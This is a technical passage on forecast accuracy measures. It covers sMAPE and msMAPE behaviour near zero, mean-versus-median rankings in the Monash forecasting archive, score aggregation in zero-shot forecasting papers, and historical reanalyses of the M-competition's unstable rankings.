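When the actual and forecast values are both zero, the forecast is perfect but sMAPE is undefined. One option is to leave the point out of the sum. *Long-Term Spatio-Temporal Forecasting of Monthly Rainfall in West Bengal Using Ensemble Learning* (2025) scores it as zero, as does the software documented in Lightning AI's *Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error (SMAPE)*, which sets a tiny minimum value for the denominator. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, requires analysts to report where a denominator is undefined and not to replace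 it silently with a constant.

When the actual value and the forecast are both zero, leaving the point out denies the method credit for a perfect forecast. Scoring it as zero gives full credit, but the score then jumps to 200% if the forecast differs from zero by more than a negligible amount. The rainfall paper's description of sMAPE as "well-behaved even in dry months" is true only if the month had some rain or the method forecast none.

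A fourth treatment changes the formula for all small values. Suilin devised it in 2017 for a competition to forecast visits to Wikipedia pages, and explains the reason in notes titled *how it works*. The competition used sMAPE, but Suilin could not train a model on it directly. Training adjusts a model's settings in whichever direction reduces the error, and when the actual value is zero, sMAPE is 200% on all sides and gives no direction. Suilin's smoothed version, now known as modified sMAPE or msMAPE, is

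$$\text{msMAPE}_i = \frac{100\%}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{|y_{i,T+h} - f_{i,h}|}{\max\left(|y_{i,T+h}| + |f_{i,h}| + \epsilon,\; 0.5 + \epsilon\right)/2}$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$. If the actual value and the forecast add up to more than 0.5, the only change is the extra 0.1 in their sum. Below that, the sum is replaced by 0.6, so the formula divides every miss by 0.3. This is a sensible floor for page visits, which are whole numbers: it applies only when nobody visited the page and the forecast was at most half a visit.

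A hypothetical example shows how much the treatments differ. A district has eight wet months with about 100 mm of rain each and four dry months with none. Method A has an sMAPE of 30% in each wet month and forecasts exactly zero for each dry month. Method B has an sMAPE of 15% in each wet month but forecasts 0.1 mm for each dry month.

| Treatment | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| sMAPE, leaving out zero against zero | 30% | 77% |
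| sMAPE, scoring zero against zero as 0% | 20% | 77% |
| msMAPE, rain in millimetres | 20% | 21% |
| msMAPE, rain in centimetres | 20% | 11% |

B is about twice as accurate when it rains and practically right when it doesn't, yet it loses badly under either version of sMAPE. The msMAPE result depends on the unit of measurement. A forecast of 0.1 mm scores 33% in a dry month, but the same forecast written as 0.01 cm scores 3%. For this reason, Hewamalage and colleagues object that no single threshold can suit both a series that reaches 1,000 and one that stays between 0 and 1. They also note that nobody has explored the statistical properties of msMAPE.

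Kreinovich and colleagues derived another modification that subtracts a fixed tolerance from each absolute error before dividing. With a tolerance of 1 mm, B's forecasts in the dry months would score zero, while a forecast of 50 mm for a dry month would still score almost 200%. The analyst has to choose the tolerance in the units of the data, but can at least base it on the precision of the rainfall measurements or the precision users need.

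### A published reversal: Traffic Hourly

The Monash archive includes both sMAPE and msMAPE results, and the two metrics give very different rankings on the Traffic Hourly dataset. This dataset has 862 series from sensors on freeways around San Francisco. Each value is the fraction of an hour that vehicles occupied the sensor, so it lies between 0 and 1, and is usually near 0. Godahewa and colleagues forecast the last week (168 hours) of each series.

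Three methods have scores on both measures. Theta combines exponential smoothing with a long-term trend. TBATS is a form of exponential smoothing that can follow daily and weekly cycles at once. DHR-ARIMA models the cycles as smooth waves and the rest with an ARIMA process.

| Traffic Hourly | Theta | TBATS | DHR-ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sMAPE | 82.44% | 70.59% | 92.58% |
| Mean msMAPE | 8.73% | 12.58% | 11.72% |
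| Median sMAPE | 74.21% | 55.69% | 86.56% |
| Median msMAPE | 8.26% | 7.58% | 10.66% |
| Mean MAE | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

TBATS has the best mean sMAPE of the three methods but the worst mean msMAPE. Switching from sMAPE to msMAPE also shrinks the scores by a factor of five to ten, although msMAPE is supposed to be a small correction.

The floor explains both. As long as the actual value and the forecast add up to no more than 0.5, every miss has the same denominator, which comes out of the sum:

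$$\text{msMAPE}_i = \frac{100\%}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|e_{i,h}|}{0.6/2} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{MAE}_i}{0.3}$$

On this dataset, msMAPE is therefore the mean absolute error (MAE) divided by 0.3, which is hardly a percentage error. Multiplying the three published mean msMAPE values by 0.3 gives 0.026, 0.038 and 0.035, which round to the listed MAEs of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04. The medians also match, as do the means and medians for the other two methods in the archive's tables.

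sMAPE and msMAPE emphasise different hours. Suppose the occupancy at night is 0.002 and the forecast is 0.006. The sMAPE for that hour is 100%, and the msMAPE is 1.3%. In the rush hour, an occupancy of 0.20 and a forecast of 0.14 give an sMAPE of 35% and an msMAPE of 20%. The night error is therefore almost three times the rush-hour error under sMAPE, but only about a fifteenth of it under msMAPE.

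This doesn't fully explain why TBATS drops from first to last. It has the lowest median on both measures, so the reversal affects only the means. Its mean msMAPE is 66% above its median, compared with 6% for Theta and 10% for DHR-ARIMA. TBATS probably forecasts most of the sensors well and a minority very badly. The 200% maximum limits how much those failures raise the mean sMAPE, but they count almost in full under msMAPE, as they would in any average of absolute errors. The MASE results fit this explanation, since TBATS has a lower median than Theta (1.380 against 1.817) but a higher mean (2.482 against 1.922).

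Storing the same data as percentages, with every value multiplied by 100, would put most hours above the floor. An occupancy of 0.05 with a forecast of 0.07 has an msMAPE of 6.7%. Stored as 5 and 7, the same pair has an msMAPE of 33.1%, close to its sMAPE of 33.3%. TBATS would then probably rank first by both measures.

The other two methods have no sMAPE for Traffic Hourly because Godahewa and colleagues leave out scores that involve a division by zero. One of them, a pooled regression trained on all the series together, has the lowest mean msMAPE, 5.97%. The sMAPE denominator is zero only when the actual value and the forecast are both zero, so the regression must be missing from the sMAPE ranking because it correctly forecast zero for at least one hour.

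### Why researchers still use it

sMAPE limits the size of each error, which is a real advantage over RMSE when data are faulty or a method occasionally fails. But the limit also means that the score barely changes as a large error gets worse. If the actual value is 10, a forecast of 1,000 scores 196% and a forecast of a million scores just under 200%. The percentage is also easy to misread, because a score of 40% can mean a forecast that is 50% too high or 33% too low.

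Another common argument for sMAPE is that it has no units. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) uses it to compare economic series of different scales, but warns that it can become unstable when the actual value and the forecast both approach zero. MASE also has no units, and zeros in the hold-out period don't make it unstable because it divides by the naive forecast's past errors. However, it is undefined for a series whose past values never changed.

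Kreinovich and colleagues offer a more theoretical defence. They regard the recorded value and the forecast as two approximations of an unknown true value, and look for the smallest percentage error that would allow both to be right. For 100 and 150, the answer is 20%, because both lie within 20% of 125. In general it is

$$\frac{|y-f|}{y+f}$$

for non-negative numbers, which is half of the sMAPE. The derivation explains why the formula doesn't distinguish the actual value from the forecast. But a benchmark does distinguish them, since it judges the forecast against the recorded value. At zero the reasoning also gives an odd result, because nothing except zero is within less than 100% of zero.

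They also argue that sMAPE favours combining two forecasts by their geometric mean, but this is mistaken. For forecasts of 1 and 100, the geometric mean is 10, and its sMAPE against the two adds up to 327%. Choosing either 1 or 100 gives a total of 196%. They set the slope of the total error to zero, which finds its maximum between the two numbers, not its minimum. For the same reason, the best forecast under sMAPE is always one of the values that could actually occur. For counts this is a whole number, and for products that rarely sell it is often zero, as Kolassa (2026) points out in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*.

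Comparability with past competitions is probably the most practical reason to keep sMAPE. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports sMAPE on the M4 competition's data and argues that zeros are much less of a concern there, because the organisers excluded negative, zero and near-zero values. The Monash tables support this, since mean sMAPE and mean msMAPE never differ by more than 0.05 percentage points on the M4 datasets. Hyndman disputed the comparability argument for M3, replying that researchers don't need sMAPE for such comparisons. The original M3 forecasts are public, so anyone can rescore them with another measure.

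Researchers still apply modified versions of sMAPE to data with small values. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) changes the denominator, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, because both of its datasets have values close to zero. In a special feature on the symmetric MAPE in the practitioners' journal Foresight, Smyl (2025) proposed a new measure for series with many zeros, in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*. Smyl also abbreviated it to msMAPE, so a paper that uses the abbreviation now needs to give the formula. Kolassa (2025), in *Know Your Errors!*, responded by calling for simulations of how any error measure behaves before people rely on it. A year later Kolassa called sMAPE "either unnecessary or dangerous". Presumably it is unnecessary for data well above zero, where the ordinary MAPE works, and dangerous for data with zeros, which it was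 supposed to handle.

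## What the mean and median columns of one published archive show

The Monash tables give both a mean and a median for every error measure, so readers can count how often choosing one over the other changes which method ranks first. Most of the methods are decades old, which makes the tables a poor guide to the current state of forecasting, but means and medians are calculated the same way for any method.

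### Twenty datasets, seven methods, one forecast origin

Earlier collections of test data consisted mostly of unrelated series. Godahewa and colleagues wanted datasets of related series, such as the sales of all products in one shop, because many newer methods train a single model on a whole dataset. Their results cover 20 datasets, from CIF 2016, with 72 series, to Kaggle Daily, with 145,063 series of daily visits to Wikipedia pages. The 20 datasets come from only ten sources. Six of the datasets come from the M4 competition, one for each frequency from hourly to yearly, and NN5 Weekly is NN5 Daily summed by week.

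Six of the seven methods fit each series separately: simple exponential smoothing (SES), ETS, ARIMA, Theta, TBATS and DHR-ARIMA. SES forecasts a weighted average of past values for every future step. The seventh method, pooled regression, fits one equation to all series in a dataset. Every dataset except Kaggle Daily has results for five methods, because TBATS and DHR-ARIMA replace ETS and ARIMA on weekly and hourly data, where they handle long or overlapping cycles better. Kaggle Daily has results for four, because pooled regression would have taken too much computing.

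Each method forecasts each series once, from a fixed origin. For competition data, Godahewa and colleagues kept the competition's forecast horizon. For other data, they mostly chose 12 months for monthly series, 8 weeks for weekly series and one week for hourly series.

Godahewa and colleagues expanded the archive to 25 datasets for the version they presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later in 2021. *Monash time series forecasting repository* (Hyndman, 2022) mentions 13 baseline methods, and anyone testing a new method can use their published scores instead of running them again. *ARIMA_PLUS* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which tests Google's forecasting software, reproduces the website's mean MASE results for 42 datasets. Its scores for the original methods on CIF 2016 and NN5 Daily match those in the first version of the archive. The comparisons below use that first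 version, which has the means and medians side by side.

### CIF 2016: means thousands of times the medians

The full results for CIF 2016, where ARIMA leads by the mean and ETS by the median, show how little the two rankings have in common:

| CIF 2016 | Mean MAE | Rank | Median MAE | Rank | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 469,059 | 1 | 80.66 | 2 | 5,815 |
| Pooled regression | 563,206 | 2 | 95.13 | 3 | 5,920 |
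| SES | 581,876 | 3 | 107.09 | 5 | 5,434 |
| ETS | 642,421 | 4 | 70.43 | 1 | 9,121 |
| Theta | 714,819 | 5 | 103.39 | 4 | 6,914 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. With $d$ for the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ for the number of methods, it is

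$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 16}{5 \times 24} = 0.2$$

The two columns also reveal something about the largest errors. The errors of ETS on the 72 series add up to 72 × 642,421, or about 46 million. Half of the series have errors no larger than the median of 70.43, so those 36 series contribute at most 2,535 to the total. The other 36 must supply the rest, which is an average of 1.28 million each. For any dataset with an even number of series,

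$$\text{largest error} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{mean} - \text{median}$$

At least one series therefore has an error about 18,000 times the median. ARIMA's errors add up to 12.5 million less than those of ETS. On the 36 series that ETS forecast best, its errors total at most 2,535, so ARIMA's total there can't be lower by more than that, and practically all of the 12.5 million difference comes from the other half of the series.

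Large units explain at least part of this. The mean MASE of ETS is 0.841, so its scaled errors on the 72 series add up to 60.6, and none can exceed that. If a series has an MAE of 1.28 million and a MASE of at most 60.6, the naive forecast must have missed by at least 21,000 on average over that series' own past, which is 300 times the median MAE. The dataset also mixes the competition's 24 banking series with its 48 artificial ones, although the archive lists them all under banking.

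Scaling the errors removes the conflict. Mean and median MASE rank the five methods in the same order: ETS, ARIMA, Theta, pooled regression, SES. The mean is only 1.4 to 1.7 times the median. Scaling also improves the ranking of Google's ARIMA_PLUS. Cheng and colleagues report that its mean MAE on CIF 2016 is 792,194, worse than any of the five, but its mean MASE of 0.957 would place it third out of six.

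### Four other datasets

On Tourism Yearly, which has 518 series and a horizon of four years, the rank of pooled regression depends on both the measure and the summary:

| Rank of pooled regression among five methods | By mean | By median |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1 | 4 |
| RMSE | 1 | 3 |
| sMAPE | 5 | 2 |
| MASE | 4 | 1 |

Pooled regression's mean sMAPE of 46.94% is by far the highest, while its median of 16.88% is almost the same as Theta's 16.83%, the lowest. The worse half of its scores must average between 77% and 94%, compared with 47% to 64% for Theta. Pooled regression applies one equation to series of very different sizes, so its errors on some small series may be many times larger than the values being forecast. Such errors would greatly increase its mean sMAPE but add little to its mean MAE, which depends mostly on the largest series.

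Kaggle Daily has a reversal of a different kind. ARIMA has the lowest mean MAE and the lowest medians for both MAE and RMSE, but Theta has the lowest mean RMSE:

| Kaggle Daily | SES | Theta | ETS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean MAE | 363.43 | 358.73 | 403.23 | 340.36 |
| Median MAE | 51.05 | 51.64 | 69.27 | 46.27 |
| Mean RMSE | 590.11 | 583.32 | 650.43 | 595.43 |
| Median RMSE | 74.58 | 75.16 | 98.97 | 68.13 |

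The archive computes RMSE for each series before taking the mean or median, so squaring affects only how days within a series are weighted against each other. ARIMA's mean RMSE is 1.75 times its mean MAE, compared with about 1.6 for the other three methods. ARIMA's forecasts seem to be closer than Theta's on most days but further off on a few, at least for the busy pages that dominate the means, so the outliers that matter here are probably single days rather than whole series.

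On Hospital, which holds monthly patient counts for 767 medical products, four of the five methods have the same median MAE of 6.67, although their means range from 17.97 for ETS to 21.76 for SES, a difference of 21%. Godahewa and colleagues apparently rounded the forecasts to whole numbers for Hospital and for Carparts, another monthly dataset of counts, so the absolute errors on each series add up to a whole number. Over the 12-month horizon, the median MAE can then change only in steps of 1/12, or about 0.08, which makes ties more likely. The Hospital medians of 6.67 and 6.83 are 80/12 and 82/12, and the Carparts medians of 0.25 and 0.33 are 3/12 and 4/12. MASE has no such steps, and its medians on Hospital differ, with Theta lowest at 0.723.

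On NN5 Daily, the mean and median rank the five methods in the same order on MAE, RMSE, sMAPE and MASE. ETS comes first, followed by Theta, ARIMA, pooled regression and SES. The mean MAE is only 7% to 15% above the median, presumably because withdrawals at the 111 cash machines are broadly similar in size. M3 Quarterly is the only other dataset on which the mean and median MAE clearly put all five methods in the same order.

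### How often the winner changes

The next table shows the number of datasets on which one method has the lowest mean error and another has the lowest median. MAE has three fewer datasets than RMSE because methods tie for the lowest published median MAE on Traffic Hourly, Carparts and Hospital. sMAPE is missing for every method on two datasets and for all but one method on a third. The last column includes only clear reversals, in which one method is more than 5% better on the mean and the other is more than 5% better on the median.

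| Measure | Datasets compared | Different winners | Clear reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| RMSE | 20 | 12 | 3 |
| sMAPE | 17 | 6 | 1 |
| MASE | 20 | 8 | 1 |

If the mean and median rankings of five methods were unrelated, their top-ranked methods would differ 80% of the time. They actually differ about 60% of the time for MAE and RMSE, 35% for sMAPE and 40% for MASE. Among the 15 datasets that allow all four comparisons, they differ on 9 for MAE, 10 for RMSE, 6 for sMAPE and 7 for MASE.

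Scaling only slightly reduces the number of cases where the mean and median give different winners, but it does much more to reduce the gap between the two measures. The mean MASE is never more than 3.9 times the median, and outside M4 Hourly it is at most about twice the median. Most of the remaining disagreements involve methods that are nearly equal on both measures. On M4 Monthly, for example, ETS has a lower mean MASE than ARIMA (0.948 versus 0.962) but a higher median (0.736 versus 0.727).

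Of the five clear reversals by MAE, scaling removes three: CIF 2016, Tourism Quarterly and M4 Yearly. On Tourism Yearly the winners still differ, but the median MASEs of the two methods are only 0.2% apart. The exception is Electricity Hourly, the consumption of 321 clients:

| Electricity Hourly | TBATS | Pooled regression |
|---|---|---|
| Mean MAE | 574.30 | 537.38 |
| Median MAE | 127.05 | 137.88 |
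| Mean MASE | 3.690 | 2.912 |
| Median MASE | 2.300 | 2.878 |

The reversal is larger after scaling than before, so the clients' different sizes can't be causing it. TBATS probably does better for most clients and much worse for a minority, as it seems to do on Traffic Hourly. The mean and median MASE of pooled regression are almost equal, which suggests that it rarely does much worse than usual. Someone who had to forecast for every client might reasonably prefer pooled regression, although its error for a typical client is 25% higher than that of TBATS.

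Some methods rank last by mean error but first or second by median error. On M4 Daily, ETS has the highest mean MASE of the five methods (1.239) and the lowest median (0.859), although all five medians are within about 1% of each other. On M4 Hourly, DHR-ARIMA has the highest mean MAE (1,311) and the second-lowest median (30.75).

The choice of summary also affects which method looks best across the archive. On the 17 datasets with a clear winner by both mean and median MAE, the wins are:

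| Method | Lowest mean MAE | Lowest median MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression | 6 | 3 |
| Theta | 5 | 3 |
| ETS | 3 | 7 |
| ARIMA | 2 | 2 |
| SES | 1 | 0 |
| TBATS | 0 | 2 |

Pooled regression leads by the mean and ETS by the median. These totals are rough, since ETS and TBATS ran on only some of the datasets. But they are hard to reconcile with Godahewa and colleagues, who rank Theta second-worst overall and write that both ETS and ARIMA outperform it. Theta has a lower mean MAE than ARIMA on 13 of the 15 datasets where both ran, and a lower median MAE on 8 of them.

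### Which series, and how much is chance?

You can't tell from a published mean and median which series cause a large gap between them, or how many do. On CIF 2016, the ETS total of 46 million could come from one series with an error of 46 million or from 36 series with errors of 1.28 million each. Removing one series would bring the mean down to at most 71 in the first case but would hardly change it in the second.

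The number of series also determines whether ARIMA's lead is more than luck. The usual check is to take the difference between the two errors on each series and divide the average difference by its standard error. The result is called $t$, and a value of about 2 or more counts as statistically significant. Suppose the methods have equal errors on all but $k$ of the $N$ series, and ARIMA's lead is spread evenly over those $k$. Then

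$$t = \sqrt{\frac{k(N-1)}{N-k}}$$

If a single series accounts for the whole lead, $t$ is exactly 1 whatever the size of the lead, because the standard error grows in proportion to the difference on that series. With 72 series, $t$ is 1.8 when three series account for the lead ($k = 3$) and 2.04 when four do ($k = 4$), so the lead would have to come from at least four series to be significant. The test isn't very reliable for such skewed data, though. The published means would be the same in all these cases.

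Godahewa and colleagues published the forecasts, so anyone can calculate the per-series errors and settle these questions. But each series has only one hold-out period, so the forecasts can't show whether ARIMA would have kept its lead over a different year.

### How later papers reused the scores

Papers on new forecasting models have often used the archive's scores as baselines. Many of these models are zero-shot, meaning they forecast a dataset without having trained on it. To claim an overall result, their developers have to combine rows whose errors range from 0.02 to over 700,000.

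*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023) tested GPT-3 on part of the archive. It divided each method's MAE on a dataset by that of a naive forecast before combining the datasets, and warned that this gives a lot of weight to datasets where methods do much better or worse than the naive forecast. Das, Kong and colleagues (2023) used the same scaling in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* to test TimesFM, Google's zero-shot model, on 18 datasets. They used the archive's mean MAE rather than its median and combined the 18 ratios with a geometric mean, giving an arithmetic version in the appendix. TimesFM came first, but its lead over N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset, was within the margin of error. *In-Context Fine-Tuning for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2024) repeated the procedure for a later version of TimesFM and reported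 a 7% improvement over N-BEATS.

Dividing by the naive forecast's MAE puts the datasets on a common scale, but it does nothing about the differences between series within a dataset. If $E_i$ is a method's error on series $i$, $E_i^b$ the naive forecast's error and $r_i$ their ratio, then

$$\frac{\sum_i E_i}{\sum_i E_i^b} = \sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{E_i^b}{\sum_j E_j^b}$$

The score for a dataset is a weighted average of the relative errors, and the series with the largest naive errors get the most weight. If the naive forecast's errors on CIF 2016 are distributed like those of SES, the half of the series with the smaller naive errors gets less than 0.01% of the total weight.

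The geometric mean limits how much one dataset can affect the overall result. When two methods are compared, the naive forecast cancels out, leaving only the ratio of their errors on each dataset. In an average over 18 datasets that includes CIF 2016, ARIMA's advantage there would lower its overall score by 1.7% relative to ETS. Using medians instead, CIF 2016 would raise it by 0.8%. This 2.5% difference from one dataset of 72 series is not negligible next to a reported improvement of 7%.

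Other papers have used different datasets and error measures. *VisionTS++* (2025) reports MAE on 29 of the archive's datasets, including CIF 2016. Cheng and colleagues used the mean MASE, which adjusts for the size of each series before averaging. They combined the results from 41 datasets using the geometric mean, leaving out M4 Yearly because most methods had no score for it, and found ARIMA_PLUS 17% more accurate than the runner-up.

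That lead may be partly due to the geometric mean's sensitivity to scores near zero. One of the 41 datasets is a single series of daily sunspot numbers with a 30-day horizon. ARIMA_PLUS has an MAE of 0.0667 on it, so its absolute errors add up to 2, and an RMSE of 0.365, so its squared errors add up to 4. Only a single error of 2 fits both totals. The sMAPE of 200% and the ordinary percentage error of 100% show that the method forecast zero on all 30 days, which was correct on 29 of them.

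This gives ARIMA_PLUS a MASE of 0.00173, compared with 0.128 for SES, Theta and ETS. That one quiet month lowers its geometric mean over all 41 datasets by about 10% relative to theirs. How much of the 17% lead this explains depends on the runner-up's score on the same series. Cheng and colleagues also report average ranks, in which a first place on the sunspot series counts the same as a first place on any other dataset. ARIMA_PLUS still leads, with an average rank of 8.5 against 9.6 for the next method.

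## What reanalyses of forecasting competitions found about unstable rankings

In a forecasting competition, specialists submit forecasts for the same set of series and the organisers score them. If the organisers publish the forecasts, anyone can rescore them with a different measure or on only some of the series. Researchers have done this since the 1980s, when they disagreed about, among other things, which method had won.

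### A victory that depended on five series

Spyros Makridakis, who later ran M3 and M4, organised the M-competition in the early 1980s. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) compared 24 methods on up to 1,001 yearly, quarterly and monthly series. The Box-Jenkins method, in which an analyst studies each series before choosing a model, took more than an hour per series. Because some methods were this slow, the organisers tested three of them on only 111 series, taking every ninth one. The other 21 methods forecast all 1,001, so readers could check whether each did equally well on the full set and the smaller one.

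Rankings by mean squared error (MSE) often differed between the 1,001 series and the 111. A method called Automatic AEP had one of the best MSEs on the 1,001 series and one of the worst on the 111. Rankings by the competition's other four measures were more consistent. They varied least by average rank, median percentage error and the share of series on which one method beat another, and more by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE).

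In 1986 the econometrician Arnold Zellner declared the competition's Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Two years later, according to Armstrong and Collopy, Chris Chatfield reanalyzed the data and showed that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had little effect.

That is about what the lognormal model predicts for very skewed errors. With a log standard deviation of 2, the worst 0.5% of series account for 92% of the total squared error. This concentration may also explain what happened to Automatic AEP. A random ninth of the series has a 55% chance of containing none of Chatfield's five, in which case other series would determine the MSE ranking. The organisers had already excluded a few series with percentage errors above 1,000%, but this does little to limit the effect of series with large values, whose absolute errors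 can be huge even when their percentage errors are small.

Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, traced the problem to scale, finding that a good MSE in the M-competition was due solely to a method's performance on a few series with large values. They also considered the argument for squared error that a method should be judged by the same measure used to fit it. They rejected this as impractical because people use the same forecast for many purposes, and they saw little evidence that matching the two measures would change how methods compare.

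Chatfield later advised readers to disregard all of the competition's MSE results. In *Generalization and Communication Issues*, Chatfield objected only to averaging squared error over series in different units, not to using it on a single series.

### How well rankings held up from one sample to another

The comparison of 111 series with 1,001 was a single check on a few measures, and Armstrong and Collopy turned the idea into a systematic test. They took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition and divided each group into five subsamples of 18 annual or about 20 quarterly series. Within each subsample, they ranked 11 methods (13 for quarterly data) by six error measures. A reliable measure should rank the methods in much the same order in every subsample.

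Five subsamples make ten pairs. For each measure, the table shows the average rank correlation over those pairs. The RMSE here is the pooled version, and the relative errors compare a method with the naive forecast:

| Measure | 1 quarter ahead | 8 quarters ahead | 1 year ahead | 6 years ahead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Median percentage error | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
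| Mean percentage error | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean of relative errors | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Median relative error | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Share of series on which the method beats the naive forecast | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

If the rankings in the five subsamples were unrelated, the average of the ten correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it would usually fall between −0.2 and 0.2. Both quarterly results for RMSE are in that range, so a method's RMSE ranking on 20 quarterly series was no better than chance at predicting its ranking on another 20.

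Armstrong and Collopy were surprised to find that the median percentage error was less stable than the mean. The difference comes entirely from the quarterly data, where the median averages 0.18 over the two horizons and the mean averages 0.60. On annual data the median is more stable (0.63 against 0.40) because of the forecasts six years ahead.

One likely reason is that there are only 20 series, so each method's median depends heavily on which series happen to fall in the middle. The mean uses all 20, so if a series is hard for both methods, most of that difficulty cancels out when they are compared. An outlier can still distort the mean, but percentage errors are less skewed than errors in raw units. Errors six years ahead are probably larger and more skewed, which would favour the median.

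The stability of the mean may also be partly spurious. MAPE favours low forecasts, so a method that tends to forecast low could rank well in every subsample without being more accurate. Armstrong and Collopy distinguish reliability, which is getting the same answer twice, from measuring the right thing.

### How many series a stable ranking needs

To show what the correlations mean in practice, Armstrong and Collopy estimated how many annual series each measure would need to match the most stable one, the share of series on which a method beats the naive forecast. They estimated that RMSE would need 170 series, compared with 18 for the most stable measure. But they put the number of series into a significance formula that should use the number of items ranked, which is 11 methods. They also assumed that the correlation would stay the same as the number of series grew, when the point of adding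 series is to raise it.

A better estimate treats each method's score in a subsample as its true score plus noise, and assumes that the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of series $n$. If the true scores vary between methods with variance $V$ and one series adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the correlation between two subsamples is

$$r = \frac{V}{V + \sigma^2/n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{V}{\sigma^2}\,n$$

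Doubling the number of series therefore doubles $r/(1-r)$. Applied to the correlations for one year ahead, this gives higher numbers for the less stable measures:

| Measure | Correlation with 18 series | Series needed, Armstrong and Collopy | Series needed, from $r/(1-r)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share beating the naive forecast | 0.82 | 18 | 18 |
| Geometric mean of relative errors | 0.81 | 18 | 19 |
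| Median relative error | 0.79 | 19 | 22 |
| Mean percentage error | 0.49 | 49 | 85 |
| Median percentage error | 0.46 | 55 | 96 |
| RMSE | 0.26 | 170 | 233 |

The new figures are rough too, since the formula is for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. The order of the measures is the same either way, and a benchmark that scores methods by RMSE needs about ten times as many series as one that uses relative errors.

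Armstrong and Collopy also compared two relative measures, one based on absolute errors and one on squared errors (Theil's U2). For each series, they divided a method's total error over the whole horizon by that of the naive forecast, then took a geometric mean over the series. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996 on the annual data and 0.991 on the quarterly data. Squaring the errors made hardly any difference once they were measured relative to the naive forecast for each series, which supports the diagnosis by Fildes and Makridakis that scale was the main problem.

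### Do the measures agree with each other?

A measure could rank methods consistently and still disagree with all the others. On one subsample of 18 annual series, the average correlation between the rankings by different measures was only 0.34. On all 90 series it was 0.68. Of the 15 pairs of measures, 12 agreed more closely on the larger set, and these are some of them, along with one that did not:

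| Pair of measures, one year ahead | 18 series | 90 series |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE and median relative error | −0.31 | 0.79 |
| Median percentage error and median relative error | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Geometric mean and median of relative errors | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| RMSE and mean percentage error | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Mean and median percentage error | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Armstrong and Collopy concluded that the measures capture the same underlying accuracy and that much of their disagreement on small samples is noise. This is convincing for some pairs of measures, such as RMSE and the median relative error, which gave almost opposite rankings on 18 series but similar ones on 90.

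The mean and median of the same percentage errors agreed less on 90 series than on 18, while agreement between the geometric mean and median of relative errors reached 0.95. This may be because, in the lognormal model, the geometric mean equals the median, but the gap between the arithmetic mean and the median depends on the spread. If two methods differ in spread, adding series will not make their arithmetic means agree with their medians. For example, on the 321 series of the Monash archive's Electricity Hourly dataset, TBATS and pooled regression swap places depending on whether they are ranked by mean or median error.

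The share of series on which a method beats the naive forecast also had correlations of only 0.29 to 0.58 with the other five measures on 90 series, presumably because it ignores how large the errors are. It was the most stable measure in the study, yet Armstrong and Collopy did not recommend it. They preferred the geometric mean of relative errors for adjusting a method's settings, the median relative error for choosing between methods on few series, and the median percentage error for choosing between them on many.

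They also averaged each method's ranks on all six measures and compared the resulting rankings of subsamples with the full sample's ranking by median percentage error. On quarterly data, where individual measures were unreliable, the combined ranks did better than the geometric mean of relative errors alone (an average correlation of 0.56 against 0.41), but on annual data they did slightly worse (0.81 against 0.85).

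### Fildes and the commentators

Robert Fildes published a companion study in the same volume of the journal. The commentaries in *Generalization and Communication Issues* discuss both. Instead of the mixed M-competition data, Fildes used series from a single telephone company, all of the same variable and all with a downward trend. Fildes favoured the geometric root mean square error. Despite its name, this is just the geometric mean of the absolute errors, because the root cancels the square:

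$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} e_i^2\right)^{1/(2N)} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} |e_i|\right)^{1/N}$$

Multiplying one series by a constant $c$ multiplies every method's geometric mean error by $c^{1/N}$, so the comparison between methods stays the same. In the five-series example, converting a factory's output from kilograms to tonnes reversed the ranking by mean error. The geometric means are 7.5 for A and 10.2 for B in kilograms, and 1.9 and 2.6 in tonnes, so A's score is 26% lower in both cases.

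Fildes found that the logarithms of the relative errors roughly followed a normal distribution across the company's series. Patrick Thompson, a researcher in decision sciences, doubted that this extended to the M-competition data. If he was right, lognormal formulas are less reliable for a mixed collection of series than for similar series from one source.

Thompson objected mainly to drawing statistical conclusions from the M-competition at all. Its organisers chose the series by quota, to cover many kinds of data, and nobody knows how to draw a random sample of all time series. Strictly speaking, then, the results apply only to the series in the competition. Fildes at least had a definite population, the company's circuits. Armstrong and Collopy in effect treated the M-competition as their population, but Thompson had too many reservations about how its series were selected to accept that.

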